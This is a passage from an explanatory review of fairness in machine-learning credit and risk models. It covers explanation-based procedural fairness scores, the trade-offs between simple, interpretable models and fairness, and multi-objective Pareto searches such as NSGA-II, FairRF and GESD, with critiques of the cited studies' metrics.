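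A difference in attributions does not prove unequal treatment in the everyday sense either. If men earn more on average, an inspector could partly guess a person's sex from the attributions even when a bank scores everybody by income alone. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a thesis by one of Mougan's co-authors, nonetheless argues that an inspector that beats chance proves that the model treats groups differently.

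### Comparing similar people

One way round this problem is to compare only people who resemble each other, as CEC does. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* turns this idea into a score in three steps:

1. Pick 50 people at random from each group and match each with the most similar person in the other group, which gives 100 pairs.
2. Calculate SHAP scores for everyone in the pairs.
3. Measure the distance between the two groups' sets of explanations, then shuffle the group labels many times and record how often the shuffled distance is at least as large.

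The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a kernel, a function that gives two explanations a high similarity when they are close together. The discrepancy adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. The process score is the p-value, which is the share of shuffles with at least as large a distance. A model passes if its score is above 0.05.

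A p-value measures how surprising a difference is, not how large it is. With few pairs, even a model with a clearly unequal process can pass. The researchers found that such models failed more reliably as they added pairs. Fair processes tend to score near 1 because each person has a close match in the other group, which makes the two sets more alike than random shuffles would be. A score of 0.1 therefore passes, but is far below what a fair process usually produces.

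The researchers tested the score on eight real datasets and a synthetic one. For each, they built one model meant to have a fair process, using only features weakly correlated with the protected attribute, and one meant to have an unfair process. The fair processes scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on every dataset except German Credit, and the unfair ones scored at most 0.012. The researchers count an outcome gap below 0.10 as fair. Four of the models show how process and outcome can combine:

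| Model | Process score | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, weakly correlated features | 0.943 | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| COMPAS, weakly correlated features | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.162 | 0.149 |
| Dutch census, all features | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.104 | 0.167 |
| German Credit, resampled, all features | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.093 |

The COMPAS model gives comparable defendants similar explanations but has large outcome gaps, presumably because the groups' records differ. The German model has an unfair process, and its outcomes are fair only by the last two measures. None of the nine models with an unfair process had a parity gap below 0.10, partly because the researchers had resampled several datasets, including German Credit, to widen their parity gaps.

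In a follow-up study, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models for parity with a penalty, the reduction and an adversary. The parity gaps shrank considerably, but the process scores stayed close to zero. According to the SHAP scores, the models now favoured the disadvantaged group through the protected attribute, which offset the group's disadvantage on other features.

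Yang and Howe (2024), in *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?*, found instead that training for fair outcomes also tended to reduce differences between explanations. The studies probably disagree because they measure different things. Yang and Howe compare each group's average explanation. Closing the gap in average scores tends to bring the groups' average explanations closer together, but it doesn't necessarily make matched people's explanations more alike.

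Matching also has a weakness, because it uses all the features, including stand-ins for the protected attribute. If a scorecard deducts points for a postcode where most residents belong to group B, the method will usually match a resident with someone else from the same postcode. Both lose the same points, so their explanations agree even though the deduction falls mostly on group B.

Small datasets can make a fair model score poorly. On German Credit, a model meant to be fair scored 0.525 when the researchers picked the pairs from 200 test records, and 0.708 when they used all 1,000. With fewer records, the pairs are less well matched, so the two people in a pair may differ in ways that legitimately change their explanations. The researchers recommend choosing pairs from at least 1,000 records.

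### Explainers disagree

A process score also depends on the explainer. Papanikou and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with DiCE, which looks for a small change to a person's record that would reverse the model's decision. For LIME and SHAP, the table gives the difference between men and women in the average attribution for sex, among people the model predicted to have high incomes. For DiCE, it gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often the suggested change included recorded sex for women and for men.

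| Data | Parity gap | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.014 | 43 |
| California, 2023 | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 10 |
| Louisiana, 2023 | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 16 |

The three explainers rank the datasets in three different orders, and only LIME's matches the order of the parity gaps. Adult looks worst under DiCE and mildest under SHAP. Yet all three explainers did better than a random feature ranking in a masking test on Adult.

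Papanikou and colleagues conclude that explanations usually show signs of bias where outcomes are unfair. In most of their comparisons, the protected attribute pushed the model towards the advantaged group. But every model that used sex as an input had a significant parity gap between men and women, so the experiments do not show how often explanations would make a fair model look biased.

Averaging the absolute values of attributions can also hide the direction of a feature's effect. On the Adult dataset, the average absolute LIME score for sex was almost the same for men and women, but the signed averages showed that sex raised the model's scores for men and lowered them for women.

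*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* reports much better agreement. Its process scores were almost perfectly correlated across SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method that multiplies each feature by its gradient. But the comparison covered only logistic regressions, where the three methods are nearly equivalent because each attribution is close to a weight times a standardised feature. It is therefore little evidence that the scores would agree for neural networks or random forests.

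### Explanations can be worse for one group

Suppose the bank explains its model with a simpler one that makes the same decisions, except that it refuses 8 of the 100 people in group A even though the bank's model approves those 8. The simpler model matches 96% of the decisions, but its parity gap is 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the bank's model. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the two gaps differ by exactly the difference between the groups' average signed errors. Here those errors are −0.08 for group A and 0 for the other group, so the simpler model understates the gap by 0.08.

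Explanations can be much less accurate for one group and still give roughly the right gap between groups, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For a neural network trained on the Adult dataset, LIME's agreement with the model differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women, but the average signed error differed by only 0.8 points. An auditor estimating the overall gap would be close, but people in one group would more often get an explanation that did not fit their decision.

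SHAP had no gap between groups in these tests when it used all the model's features, because its scores are designed to add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features. This matters for lenders, whose refusal letters list only a few main reasons.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* tested six explainers on three datasets and found SHAP and integrated gradients more prone to group disparities than the other methods. The disparities were more common for complex, non-linear models. The two results do not conflict, because the study's test for complex models checks the ranking of features and not the total. It adds noise to the features that an explanation ranks as unimportant and measures how far the prediction moves.

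Making the model's outcomes fairer does not remove these differences. Balagopalan and colleagues trained a network against an adversary on Law School data, then trained a small decision tree to imitate it. The gap between racial groups in how often the tree agreed with the network fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in agreement measured by AUC rose from 5.8 points to 7.0.

### What the data cannot settle

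Popoola and Sheppard define explanations as fair if, among people with the same task-relevant features, the distribution of explanations does not depend on the group. They argue that nobody can establish this from observed data without causal assumptions, because the comparison concerns the same person with two values of the protected attribute, and real records show only one.

A loan applicant might be a woman with four years in her job, in a dataset where men average two years more. If the difference arises because women take more career breaks, she might have had six years as a man. If it arises because different kinds of men and women apply for loans, she might still have had four. Both explanations of the difference fit the same records, but they imply different comparisons. With the earlier weight of 0.02 per year, the attribution for years in the job differs by 0.04 between the two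 comparisons.

The argument is stronger for this counterfactual question than for Popoola and Sheppard's definition. The definition compares different people who share the same relevant features, and a bank can estimate that comparison with enough data. But the data cannot determine which features are relevant and which are stand-ins for the protected attribute. For example, a bank that counts the postcode as relevant compares only people from the same area, and it may reach the opposite verdict if it leaves the postcode out and compares people across areas.

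EDiff does not require a real counterpart, but the bank still needs causal assumptions to decide whether other features should change along with the attribute.

Explanations can also look fair when the model is not. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations produced from a model's inputs and outputs alone can never certify that its process is fair. Such explanations can still reveal a problem worth investigating, and an auditor with access to the model's internal workings can examine those too. Using several explainers helps, since a difference that appears under all of them is less likely to come from one method's assumptions. If none of them finds a problem, that is weaker evidence, because they can all miss the same one.

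Even perfect attributions would cover only part of what lawyers mean by a fair procedure. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Xiang and Raji argue that the machine-learning definition of procedural fairness is too narrow and should include the system around the algorithm and how people use it. A process score does not measure whether a refused applicant can correct a mistake in the records or appeal.

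### Do explanations help people notice unfairness?

Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, ran an experiment in which more than 160 crowd workers judged the fairness of machine-learning systems using four styles of explanation. People considered some styles inherently less fair, while others increased their confidence that the system was fair. The best style for exposing a bias throughout the model was not necessarily the best for exposing an unfair discrepancy between individual cases. People's existing views about algorithms also affected their reactions.

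Public approval of an explanation is hard to treat as evidence that the model is fair, because a refused applicant usually sees only one explanation, which doesn't show how the model treats other groups.

Studies of trust also suggest caution. Balagopalan and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people wrongly trusted the explanations they considered most useful. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes, possibly because of information overload. These experiments concern errors in general, so they are only indirect evidence about unfair decisions.

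Unequal explanation quality could worsen unfairness. Suppose a diagnostic model relies on the name of the hospital instead of the symptoms. If the explanations reveal this for men but wrongly list fever and heart rate for women, doctors will overrule the model for men and trust it for women. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated decisions made with unequal explanations and found that larger quality gaps could lead to less accurate decisions for some groups, but no real decision-makers took part.

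### When the score becomes the training target

Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks directly for a fairer process. Their penalty, like CEC's, grows with the difference between the explanations for matched people from the two groups. To save time, they used the model's gradients as explanations during training and used SHAP for the final score.

Averaged over seven datasets, the process score rose from 0.158 to 0.917 and the parity gap fell from 0.191 to 0.122, while accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.5%. Training took about twice as long.

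Computing the final explanation score with a different explainer from the one in the training penalty is a useful safeguard. A gradient shows how much a small change in a feature would move the model's score, and a linear score has the same gradient for everybody. A penalty on differences between gradients would therefore be zero for a linear score that deducts points for being a woman. The SHAP scores for the protected attribute fell almost to zero on all seven datasets, so the networks did not exploit this gap. But a team that also uses the SHAP score to choose the penalty's weight is tuning the model to SHAP, and needs another explainer for an independent check.

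A model can also meet the target by barely distinguishing between people, as some models trained for EDiff and CEC did. When Wang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 2 on Law School, the parity gap fell from 0.063 to 0.004, but they did not report accuracy at the higher weight. Balagopalan and colleagues used another method to reduce the gap on the same data to about 0.01, and their network predicted that more than 99% of students would pass the bar exam. Wang and colleagues' network may have done something similar.

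Wang and colleagues conclude that an unfair process affects outcomes more than biased data does. To test this, they trained some networks with the penalty reversed, which rewarded different explanations for similar people. On the biased datasets, these networks had parity gaps of 0.15 to 0.34, compared with 0.004 to 0.26 for networks trained for a fair process. But the gaps in the reversed-penalty networks depend on how strongly the researchers rewarded unfairness, so the comparison does not show which cause matters more in ordinary models.

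A fairer process does not always narrow the outcome gap. On COMPAS, the penalty raised the process score from 0.62 to 0.98, but the parity gap widened from 0.239 to 0.261.

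## Do simple, readable models give up accuracy or fairness?

A bank that uses a model small enough to read, such as a four-line scorecard or a short decision tree, needs no separate explainer and may find the model easier to check for bias. However, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that under certain conditions a simple rule gives up both accuracy and equity.

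### What happens when a rule merges applicants

In their setup, each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features and belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. The features fully determine the applicant's probability of repayment, so the group makes no further difference. But the higher the repayment probability for a set of features, the more the advantaged group outnumbers the disadvantaged group among applicants with those features. The bank ranks the applicants and lends to as many as it can afford. Efficiency is the borrowers' average repayment probability, and equity is the share of loans that go to the disadvantaged group.

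A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell is defined by the values of some features, regardless of the others, and everyone in it gets the cell's true average as their score. Dropping features from a model creates such cells, and so does a decision tree, whose leaves are the cells.

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each group, and group B is the disadvantaged one:

| Income | Payment record | Repayment probability | Group A | Group B |
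|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Clean | 0.9 | 40 | 10 |
| High | Missed payments | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Low | Clean | 0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| Low | Missed payments | 0.2 | 20 | 60 |

If the bank ignores payment records, the first two rows merge into a cell of 80 people with an average of 0.75. It has money for 45 loans, so it has to pick 45 of the 80 at random. The next table compares this rule with three others.

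| How the bank picks 45 borrowers | Average repayment probability | Share of loans to group B |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 75.0% | 25% |
| Income, but group B's ten best applicants go first | 76.7% | 33% |
| Income and group | 76.7% | 0% |
| Income and payment record | 90.0% | 20% |

The second rule beats the first on both goals, and does at least as well for any other number of loans. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule can be improved on in this way. The proof's basic step is to find a cell containing disadvantaged applicants who are better than the cell's average, or advantaged applicants who are worse, and move some of them out.

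Their second theorem concerns the third rule. High-income applicants repay 77% of the time in group A and 70% in group B, because fewer of those in group B have clean records. A bank that sees the records gains nothing from knowing the group, but one that ignores the records does better by favouring group A. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial disparities in callbacks grew after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

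Simplifying a model can even make group membership the most useful single feature. Suppose an applicant is creditworthy if they pass at least two of three checks, and people pass each check with probability 0.9 in group A and 0.1 in group B. If a bank lends to half of all applicants and looks at only one check, 91% of its borrowers are creditworthy. If it looks only at group membership, 97% are.

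### What the theorem depends on

The better rule in the example puts group B's applicants ahead of people in group A with identical records, which a lender is not allowed to do. If the bank cannot use group membership, it cannot improve on the income rule for every number of loans. The 80 high-income applicants are the 80 safest, so any rule that is as efficient at 80 loans must lend to them first. If it favours those with clean records among the 80, group B's share falls. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups may be defined by something that decision-makers can lawfully consider, such as living in a poor region, and that analyses like theirs should inform what the law prohibits.

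Their definition of equity also matters, because under it a larger share for group B is always better. If the bank makes only ten loans, the improved rule gives all of them to group B. The statistical parity gap is then ten percentage points in B's favour, compared with five points in A's favour under the income rule. The theorem therefore does not hold when equity is measured by the statistical parity gap.

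The theorem compares simple rules with true repayment probabilities, which are not available to any trained model. Its general version covers any rule, however complicated, that ignores the group and gives the same score to people with different true probabilities. A neural network that cannot distinguish two kinds of applicant therefore has the same problem as a short tree. The theorem describes the harm from losing information, so a readable model gives up more than a black box only if it loses more information.

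The disadvantage must also hold at every level of quality. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which the groups' averages are 0.182 and 0.174, but group B has more of the very best applicants, and one simple rule cannot be improved. The theorem does not cover scorecards that add up points, because they do not sort people into cells with true averages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave such linear models as an open question. In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Agarwal (2021), who is not the Agarwal of the reduction method, proves a similar result for yes-or-no classifiers.

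### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against using black boxes with added explanations for high-stakes decisions. *FairMOE* (Germino, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) draws on this argument, noting that added explanations cannot fully reproduce a black box, so some will be wrong. It also acknowledges that readable models can take experts more time to build well and sometimes miss patterns that a black box would find.

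FairMOE lets a user cap the share of applicants whose decisions come from black-box models. It trains four types of model that the researchers class as interpretable (logistic regression, decision tree, naive Bayes and nearest neighbours) and three black boxes. For each applicant, it flips the protected attributes in the record and keeps the models whose predictions change least. Other small models then estimate which of those is most likely to be right. Within the cap, FairMOE uses black boxes for the applicants for whom they have the largest estimated advantage.

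On nine datasets, including Adult and German Credit, raising the budget from 0% to 100% increased accuracy by less than 1% on all but one. Even with no limit, FairMOE used black boxes for only 37% of predictions on average. The researchers also ranked 19 methods on predictive performance and on group fairness, where a lower average rank is better. Some of the results were:

| Method | Predictive performance | Group fairness |
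|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.17 | 12.28 |
| Decision tree | 9.72 | 10.41 |
| Random forest | 9.53 | 9.29 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 5.05 | 13.40 |
| Reduction of Agarwal and colleagues | 8.77 | 7.23 |
| FairMOE, no black boxes | 9.90 | 7.80 |
| FairMOE, no limit | 9.49 | 7.25 |

Boosted trees predicted best, but logistic regression ranked above random forest. The simpler models were not clearly less fair. XGBoost ranked below both logistic regression and the decision tree on fairness, although naive Bayes, which is also simple, came last with 14.84.

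These results compare types of model and give little evidence about the effect of model size. The trees could be up to 15 levels deep, and the logistic regression had 443 input features on one dataset. Even without black-box models, FairMOE chooses among four models with the help of several others, so nobody could read the whole system at a glance. The evidence supports using logistic regression on tabular data more strongly than it supports using a four-line scorecard.

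Other studies are also inconclusive. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability in models for public policy, but it also found that interpretable models were no more explainable than black boxes. *Neural Additive Experts* notes that strictly additive models often predict less well because they can only sum a separate contribution from each feature.

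A small loss of accuracy on a test set may not lead to worse decisions. If loan officers can see that a scorecard deducted points for a missed payment that never happened, they can correct the error, but test-set accuracy does not measure the benefit of such corrections. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, argues more generally that a trade-off between two metrics does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them.

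### Do fairer trees have to be bigger?

Valdivia, Sánchez-Monedero and Casillas (2020), in *How fair can we go in machine learning?*, used a genetic algorithm to tune decision trees and logistic regressions for low error and a small difference in false-positive rates between groups. The algorithm searched over settings such as a tree's maximum depth. They measured error as 1 minus the geometric mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates. The table compares the most accurate trees on their Pareto fronts with trees from the middle of the fronts, averaged over ten runs.

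| Dataset | Test error | Gap in false-positive rates | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.182 → 0.222 | 0.072 → 0.046 | 96 → 352 |
| German Credit | 0.324 → 0.355 | 0.170 → 0.113 | 22 → 34 |
| COMPAS, any reoffending | 0.337 → 0.362 | 0.129 → 0.070 | 51 → 238 |
| COMPAS, violent reoffending | 0.332 → 0.374 | 0.103 → 0.055 | 35 → 110 |

The fairer trees were larger on every dataset in the table. Valdivia and colleagues expected this, because equalising the groups' false-positive rates requires the tree to divide people more finely. The tree could, for example, split on the protected attribute and then use different cut-offs for each group.

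But the search did little to keep trees small, since it used the number of leaves only to break exact ties. Some of the growth may also come from overfitting. At the fairest end of the Adult front, the average tree had 946 leaves and about twice the error of the most accurate one. Its fairness gap was 0.0003 on the data that guided the search and 0.008 on new data. A search that also penalised or limited the number of leaves might find smaller trees that are just as fair.

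The paper's percentages for fairness gains are misleading. For the last three datasets in the table, it reports improvements of 66%, 54% and 53%, but these are the shares of the gap that remained. The actual reductions were 34%, 46% and 47%. The same mistake makes logistic regression look unable to become fairer on COMPAS, where the paper reports a 16% improvement. The gap actually fell by 84%, from 0.386 to 0.060, while error rose from 0.331 to 0.419. The trees still offered better compromises, since the middle one had a similar gap and a much lower error.

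*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) uses mathematical optimisation to search for the best tree under a fairness limit. It finds that shallow trees often lose only a little accuracy, and that the choice of fairness method can change the results greatly. *SoK* (2023), a review of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, reports that Jabbari and colleagues found a complex trade-off between fairness and interpretability that varies with the data. It also cites work on predicting reoffending in which fairness methods often needed transformations that made the models hard to interpret.

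### Correcting bias without losing the explanation

Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, start from a model that a lender has already trained, usually a large set of boosted trees. They subtract a correction from its score:

new score = old score − (θ₀ + θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + …).

Each w is calculated from the applicant's record or from the old model, such as the output of one of its trees. Training adjusts only the θs, to minimise the prediction loss plus a weighted fairness penalty. One penalty is the parity gap averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, which is useful when the lender has not yet chosen a threshold. The new score does not use the protected attribute.

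Subtracting a correction from a model also subtracts the correction's SHAP scores from the model's, so the lender can explain every corrected model without running the explainer again. For example, the earlier scoring formula gives 0.02 points for each year in the job, and the average is five years. If that feature favours men, the lender might subtract 0.01 × (years − 5). The refused applicant with ten years in the job then scores 0.30 instead of 0.35. The SHAP score for years in the job falls from +0.10 to +0.05, and the others stay the same.

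Here "explainable" means the lender can calculate feature attributions. A corrected set of boosted trees is no easier to read than the original. The corrected scorecard is still a scorecard only because the correction uses a feature the scorecard already had.

### Simplicity as a limit on the search

Goals based on attributions, such as EDiff, leave the type of model open and add a penalty to the loss. A simplicity requirement instead restricts which models the bank may consider. A model's size is a whole number, so, like the number of correct decisions, it has no useful gradient for training to follow. A penalty on size would also need a weight. Freitas (2024) observes in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications* that a user can easily say that accuracy matters more than size, but would struggle to justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

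A limit such as "at most five features" avoids both problems. With 20 features, there are 15,504 sets of exactly five. A computer can fit a scorecard to each, discard those with a parity gap above 0.10, and keep the most accurate of the rest. This search needs no surrogate for size or the gap.

Raising the limit from five features to ten cannot worsen the best available trade-offs on the training data, because every five-feature scorecard is still allowed. The gap between the two Pareto fronts shows how much accuracy or fairness is lost under the five-feature limit. On new data the loss may be smaller, or the five-feature models may even do better, since small models are less prone to overfitting. A limit on features can also rule out the fairest models. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025), which studies models that are almost equally accurate, finds that such limits narrow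 the available trade-offs and may harm some subgroups more than others.

A bank can also require a readable model for only some decisions. In a hybrid model, a short list of rules decides the cases it covers, and a black box decides the rest. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, ask who gets the readable decisions. If the rules cover 70 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, then 55% of all decisions are readable, but the coverage gap between the groups is 30 percentage points.

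The researchers trained about 10,000 models with each of four methods on COMPAS, Adult and US employment data. The readable rules decided a larger share of cases for some groups than for others. This gap was usually largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of all cases, and in several settings it came close to 100 percentage points. On COMPAS, one method generally gave African-American defendants readable decisions less often than other groups. Models with nearly the same accuracy also differed in which individuals their rules covered.

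Two of the methods search for rule lists that give at least a minimum share of readable decisions. The researchers capped the coverage gap at five points, so the search discards any new best list with a larger gap. On COMPAS, coverage gaps on new data shrank substantially, while accuracy barely changed and the lists grew only slightly. Outcome fairness often improved too, although the search did not optimise for it. Among the models with the most readable decisions, tightening the limit from 25 points to five reduced one method's average equal opportunity gap from about 0.25 to 0.18. The tighter limit did not make it any less arbitrary who received a readable decision, since similar applicants could still receive a readable decision from one model and an opaque one from another, equally accurate model.

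## How can a whole set of trade-offs be found?

A bank that wants to see its options can train one model for each of many weights or limits, but this wastes a lot of computing. When Wei and Niethammer trained 1,500 networks per dataset this way, at most 89 were undominated. Two kinds of algorithm search for the Pareto front more directly. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of models and create new ones by recombining the best. Gradient methods change a model in small steps that each improve every goal at once.

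### Evolving a population with NSGA-II

Several fairness searches use NSGA-II, the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II, which Deb and colleagues published in 2002. Each candidate is a short list of settings. One might hold a learning rate (how far training moves the model at each step), a number of epochs (passes through the training data) and an approval threshold. To evaluate a candidate, the computer trains a model with those settings and measures it on every goal. The search then works as follows:

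1. Evaluate a starting population of random candidates.
2. Pick parents, favouring the better candidates, and create as many children as there are parents.
3. Evaluate the children and pool them with the parents.
4. Give rank 1 to every candidate in the pool that no other dominates. Set those aside, give rank 2 to the undominated candidates among the rest, and so on.
5. Fill the next population from the best ranks down. If only part of a rank fits, keep the candidates in the least crowded parts of the front.
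6. Repeat for a fixed number of generations and return the candidates of rank 1.

Children come from crossover, which swaps settings between two parents, and mutation. Suppose one parent has a learning rate of 0.01, 20 epochs and a threshold of 0.5, and the other has 0.001, 60 epochs and 0.4. Swapping the epochs and threshold gives one child with 0.01, 60 epochs and 0.4, and another with 0.001, 20 epochs and 0.5. Mutation then occasionally changes a setting at random, so the search can try values that neither parent had.

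To see the ranking at work, take the bank's five models from the start, add a sixth, and suppose that the next population has room for only three:

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Rank | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 1 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.23 | 2 | |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 1 | infinite |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 2 | |

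Crowding distance measures how far apart a model's two neighbours on the front are. Model 2 lies between models 1 and 4, whose accuracies differ by 0.06 and whose gaps differ by 0.20. The front spans 0.10 in accuracy and 0.23 in the gap, so model 2's distance is 0.06/0.10 + 0.20/0.23 = 1.47. The search gives models at the ends of the front an infinite distance so that it keeps them. Here it keeps models 1, 2 and 5 and drops model 4, which many banks would consider the best compromise. Larger populations make such losses less likely.

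NSGA-II only compares results, so its objectives don't need gradients. A bank can optimise the real parity gap instead of a surrogate, or the number of leaves in a tree. But every candidate needs its own training run, so most searches evolve only a few settings and learn the model's weights through ordinary training.

### Searching over a random forest's settings

d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, apply NSGA-II to random forests, with accuracy and the parity gap as the goals. A candidate consists of five settings for the forest, such as the number and depth of its trees, and a share between 10% and 100%. The algorithm picks that share of the training records at random and flips the protected attribute in each. There are 13,230 possible combinations. With a population of 50 and 25 generations, a search trains roughly 200 forests, because only about six candidates per generation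 are new. This takes about ten minutes on a machine with 32 processors.

Flipping the protected attribute in half of the records makes it uninformative, much like deleting it. Men in Adult have high incomes more often, so if the algorithm flips all of the records, a forest trained on them learns to give higher scores to people recorded as women. The records are correct at test time, so women get those higher scores. The model then narrows the gap by using the protected attribute directly, which lenders are not allowed to do.

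The table shows accuracy and the parity gap by sex, averaged over 20 random splits. FairRF's figures are averages over all the models on its front.

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Forests with random settings and flips | FairRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.1%, 0.191 | 84.2%, 0.180 | 85.6%, 0.164 |
| COMPAS | 64.9%, 0.170 | 65.8%, 0.124 | 66.8%, 0.088 |
| German Credit | 75.4%, 0.061 | 74.7%, 0.057 | 74.9%, 0.046 |

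Random settings and flips account for part of the improvement, and the evolutionary search adds to it. Results against existing fairness methods were mixed. Reweighing with logistic regression produced the most undominated models when the parity gap was the fairness goal, even though FairRF optimises that gap directly. Results also depend on the type of model. When d'Alosio and colleagues ran the same search with five types of model, random forests had the largest hypervolume in five of eight settings, and logistic regression or support vector machines had the largest in the other three.

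FairRF is an example of multi-objective hyperparameter optimisation, the subject of Karl and colleagues' survey. Besides evolution, the next settings can be chosen by random search or Bayesian optimisation. Random search ignores earlier results when it picks settings, so many machines can work at once. Bayesian optimisation fits a quick statistical model to the results so far to predict the score on each goal. It then trains a candidate that should enlarge the hypervolume. This extra calculation is worthwhile when each training run takes hours.

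Thresholds don't need such a search, because a bank can try hundreds of them on one trained model in seconds, as Wilms and Heitz did when they traced their front. If the threshold is included among the settings being searched, the search trains a new model each time the threshold changes.

### Explanation stability as a third goal

In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard use NSGA-II with AUC, the parity gap and a measure of explanation disparity as goals. The measure, Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity (GESD), concerns how much a person's explanation changes when their record changes slightly. They calculate it in four steps:

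1. Average a person's SHAP and LIME scores, feature by feature, into one explanation.
2. Make several altered copies of the record by adding random noise and resetting some features to a baseline, such as the average.
3. Explain each copy in the same way, and add up the absolute changes in the feature scores to get a total change Δ.
4. Convert each Δ to a stability score of 1/(1 + Δ), and average over the copies.

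GESD is the difference in average stability between the groups. For example, the refused loan applicant from the start had scores of −0.10 for income, −0.15 for missed payments and +0.10 for years in the job. If an altered copy of the applicant gets −0.08, −0.17 and +0.09, Δ is 0.05 and the stability is 0.95. If stability averages 0.95 in group A and 0.90 in group B, GESD is 0.05.

GESD measures the quality of explanations, not whether their content is the same for both groups. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial data, the model used the protected attribute to cancel the effect of its proxy. If the groups are the same size, their explanations are mirror images and equally stable, so the parity gap and GESD are both zero.

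GESD can also be above zero for a scorecard that applies one formula to everyone. In a linear model, resetting a feature to its average reduces that feature's SHAP score to zero. People whose records are far from the average therefore have less stable explanations, and if one group has more such people, GESD rises.

Popoola and Sheppard checked whether SHAP and LIME detect the same differences. On the Recidivism data, they compared the two groups' stability scores, both for a network from their search and for a logistic regression trained with reweighing. The table gives the p-values. A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

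| Model | SHAP alone | LIME alone | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network from the search | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Logistic regression with reweighing | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

For the network, SHAP alone did not show a difference that SHAP and LIME together did. Popoola and Sheppard take this as a reason to average the two. But LIME alone also showed it, and for the logistic regression the average hid what LIME showed, so it would be safer to report each explainer separately. LIME also draws random samples around each record, so some of the instability it shows may come from the explainer and not the model.

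The search varied only the learning rate, the number of epochs and the threshold of a small neural network, none of which is meant to improve fairness. Its goals also leave a loophole, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. A model can therefore approve everybody, which gives a parity gap of zero, without losing any AUC. The selected models did not go that far, but on the Portuguese grades the selected network had the highest AUC of the four methods (0.94) and the lowest F1 (0.69, against 0.75 to 0.85), which suggests a badly placed threshold. Using accuracy or F1 instead of AUC would close the loophole.

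The search had the best AUC on three of the four datasets, but the smallest parity gap only on German Credit. On the mathematics grades its gap was 0.16, while the reduction, reweighing and adversarial debiasing had gaps of 0.03 or 0.04. Reweighing had the lowest GESD on all four datasets, tying on German Credit, although it takes no account of explanations. Reweighing used logistic regression, so the type of model probably affected GESD more than the search did.

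### Groups defined by several attributes

A model can look fair when men are compared with women, and Black people with white people, and still treat Black women worse than everyone else. In *MESD*, Popoola and Sheppard therefore compare groups that combine several protected attributes, such as the eight groups formed by age, race and sex in the Adult dataset. They rescale each SHAP and LIME explanation to the same total size before averaging, so that the explainer with larger numbers doesn't dominate the average. They then measure stability much as before, separately for each true label.

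Some of these groups are tiny, so Popoola and Sheppard pull the estimates for small groups towards the overall average. A group's own average gets a weight of n/(n + λ), where n is the group's size and λ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose 10 people have an average stability of 0.65, the overall average is 0.75 and λ is 30. Their own average gets a weight of 0.25, and the adjusted estimate is 0.725. This reduces noise but also hides part of any real disadvantage a small group has.

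The final step is meant to emphasise the worst-off groups. MESD gives each pair of groups a risk equal to 1 minus the lower of their two stability scores. It then sets a cut-off that separates out, say, the riskiest quarter of pairs, weights each pair by how far its risk exceeds the cut-off, and takes the weighted average of the pairs' differences in stability.

The published MESD formula can return zero when groups are very unequal, because every pair that includes the worst-off group has the same risk. On Recidivism, the four groups had stabilities of 0.74, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.89 under reweighing. Three of the six pairs include the group at 0.74, and all have a risk of 0.26. A cut-off at the riskiest quarter is then also 0.26, so no pair exceeds it and MESD is zero, even though one group trails the others by 0.11 to 0.15. Popoola and Sheppard report average MESD scores between 0.003 and 0.016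 for this dataset, far smaller than those differences, as one would expect if the weights were often zero. The difference between the most and least stable groups would be a simpler measure without this problem.

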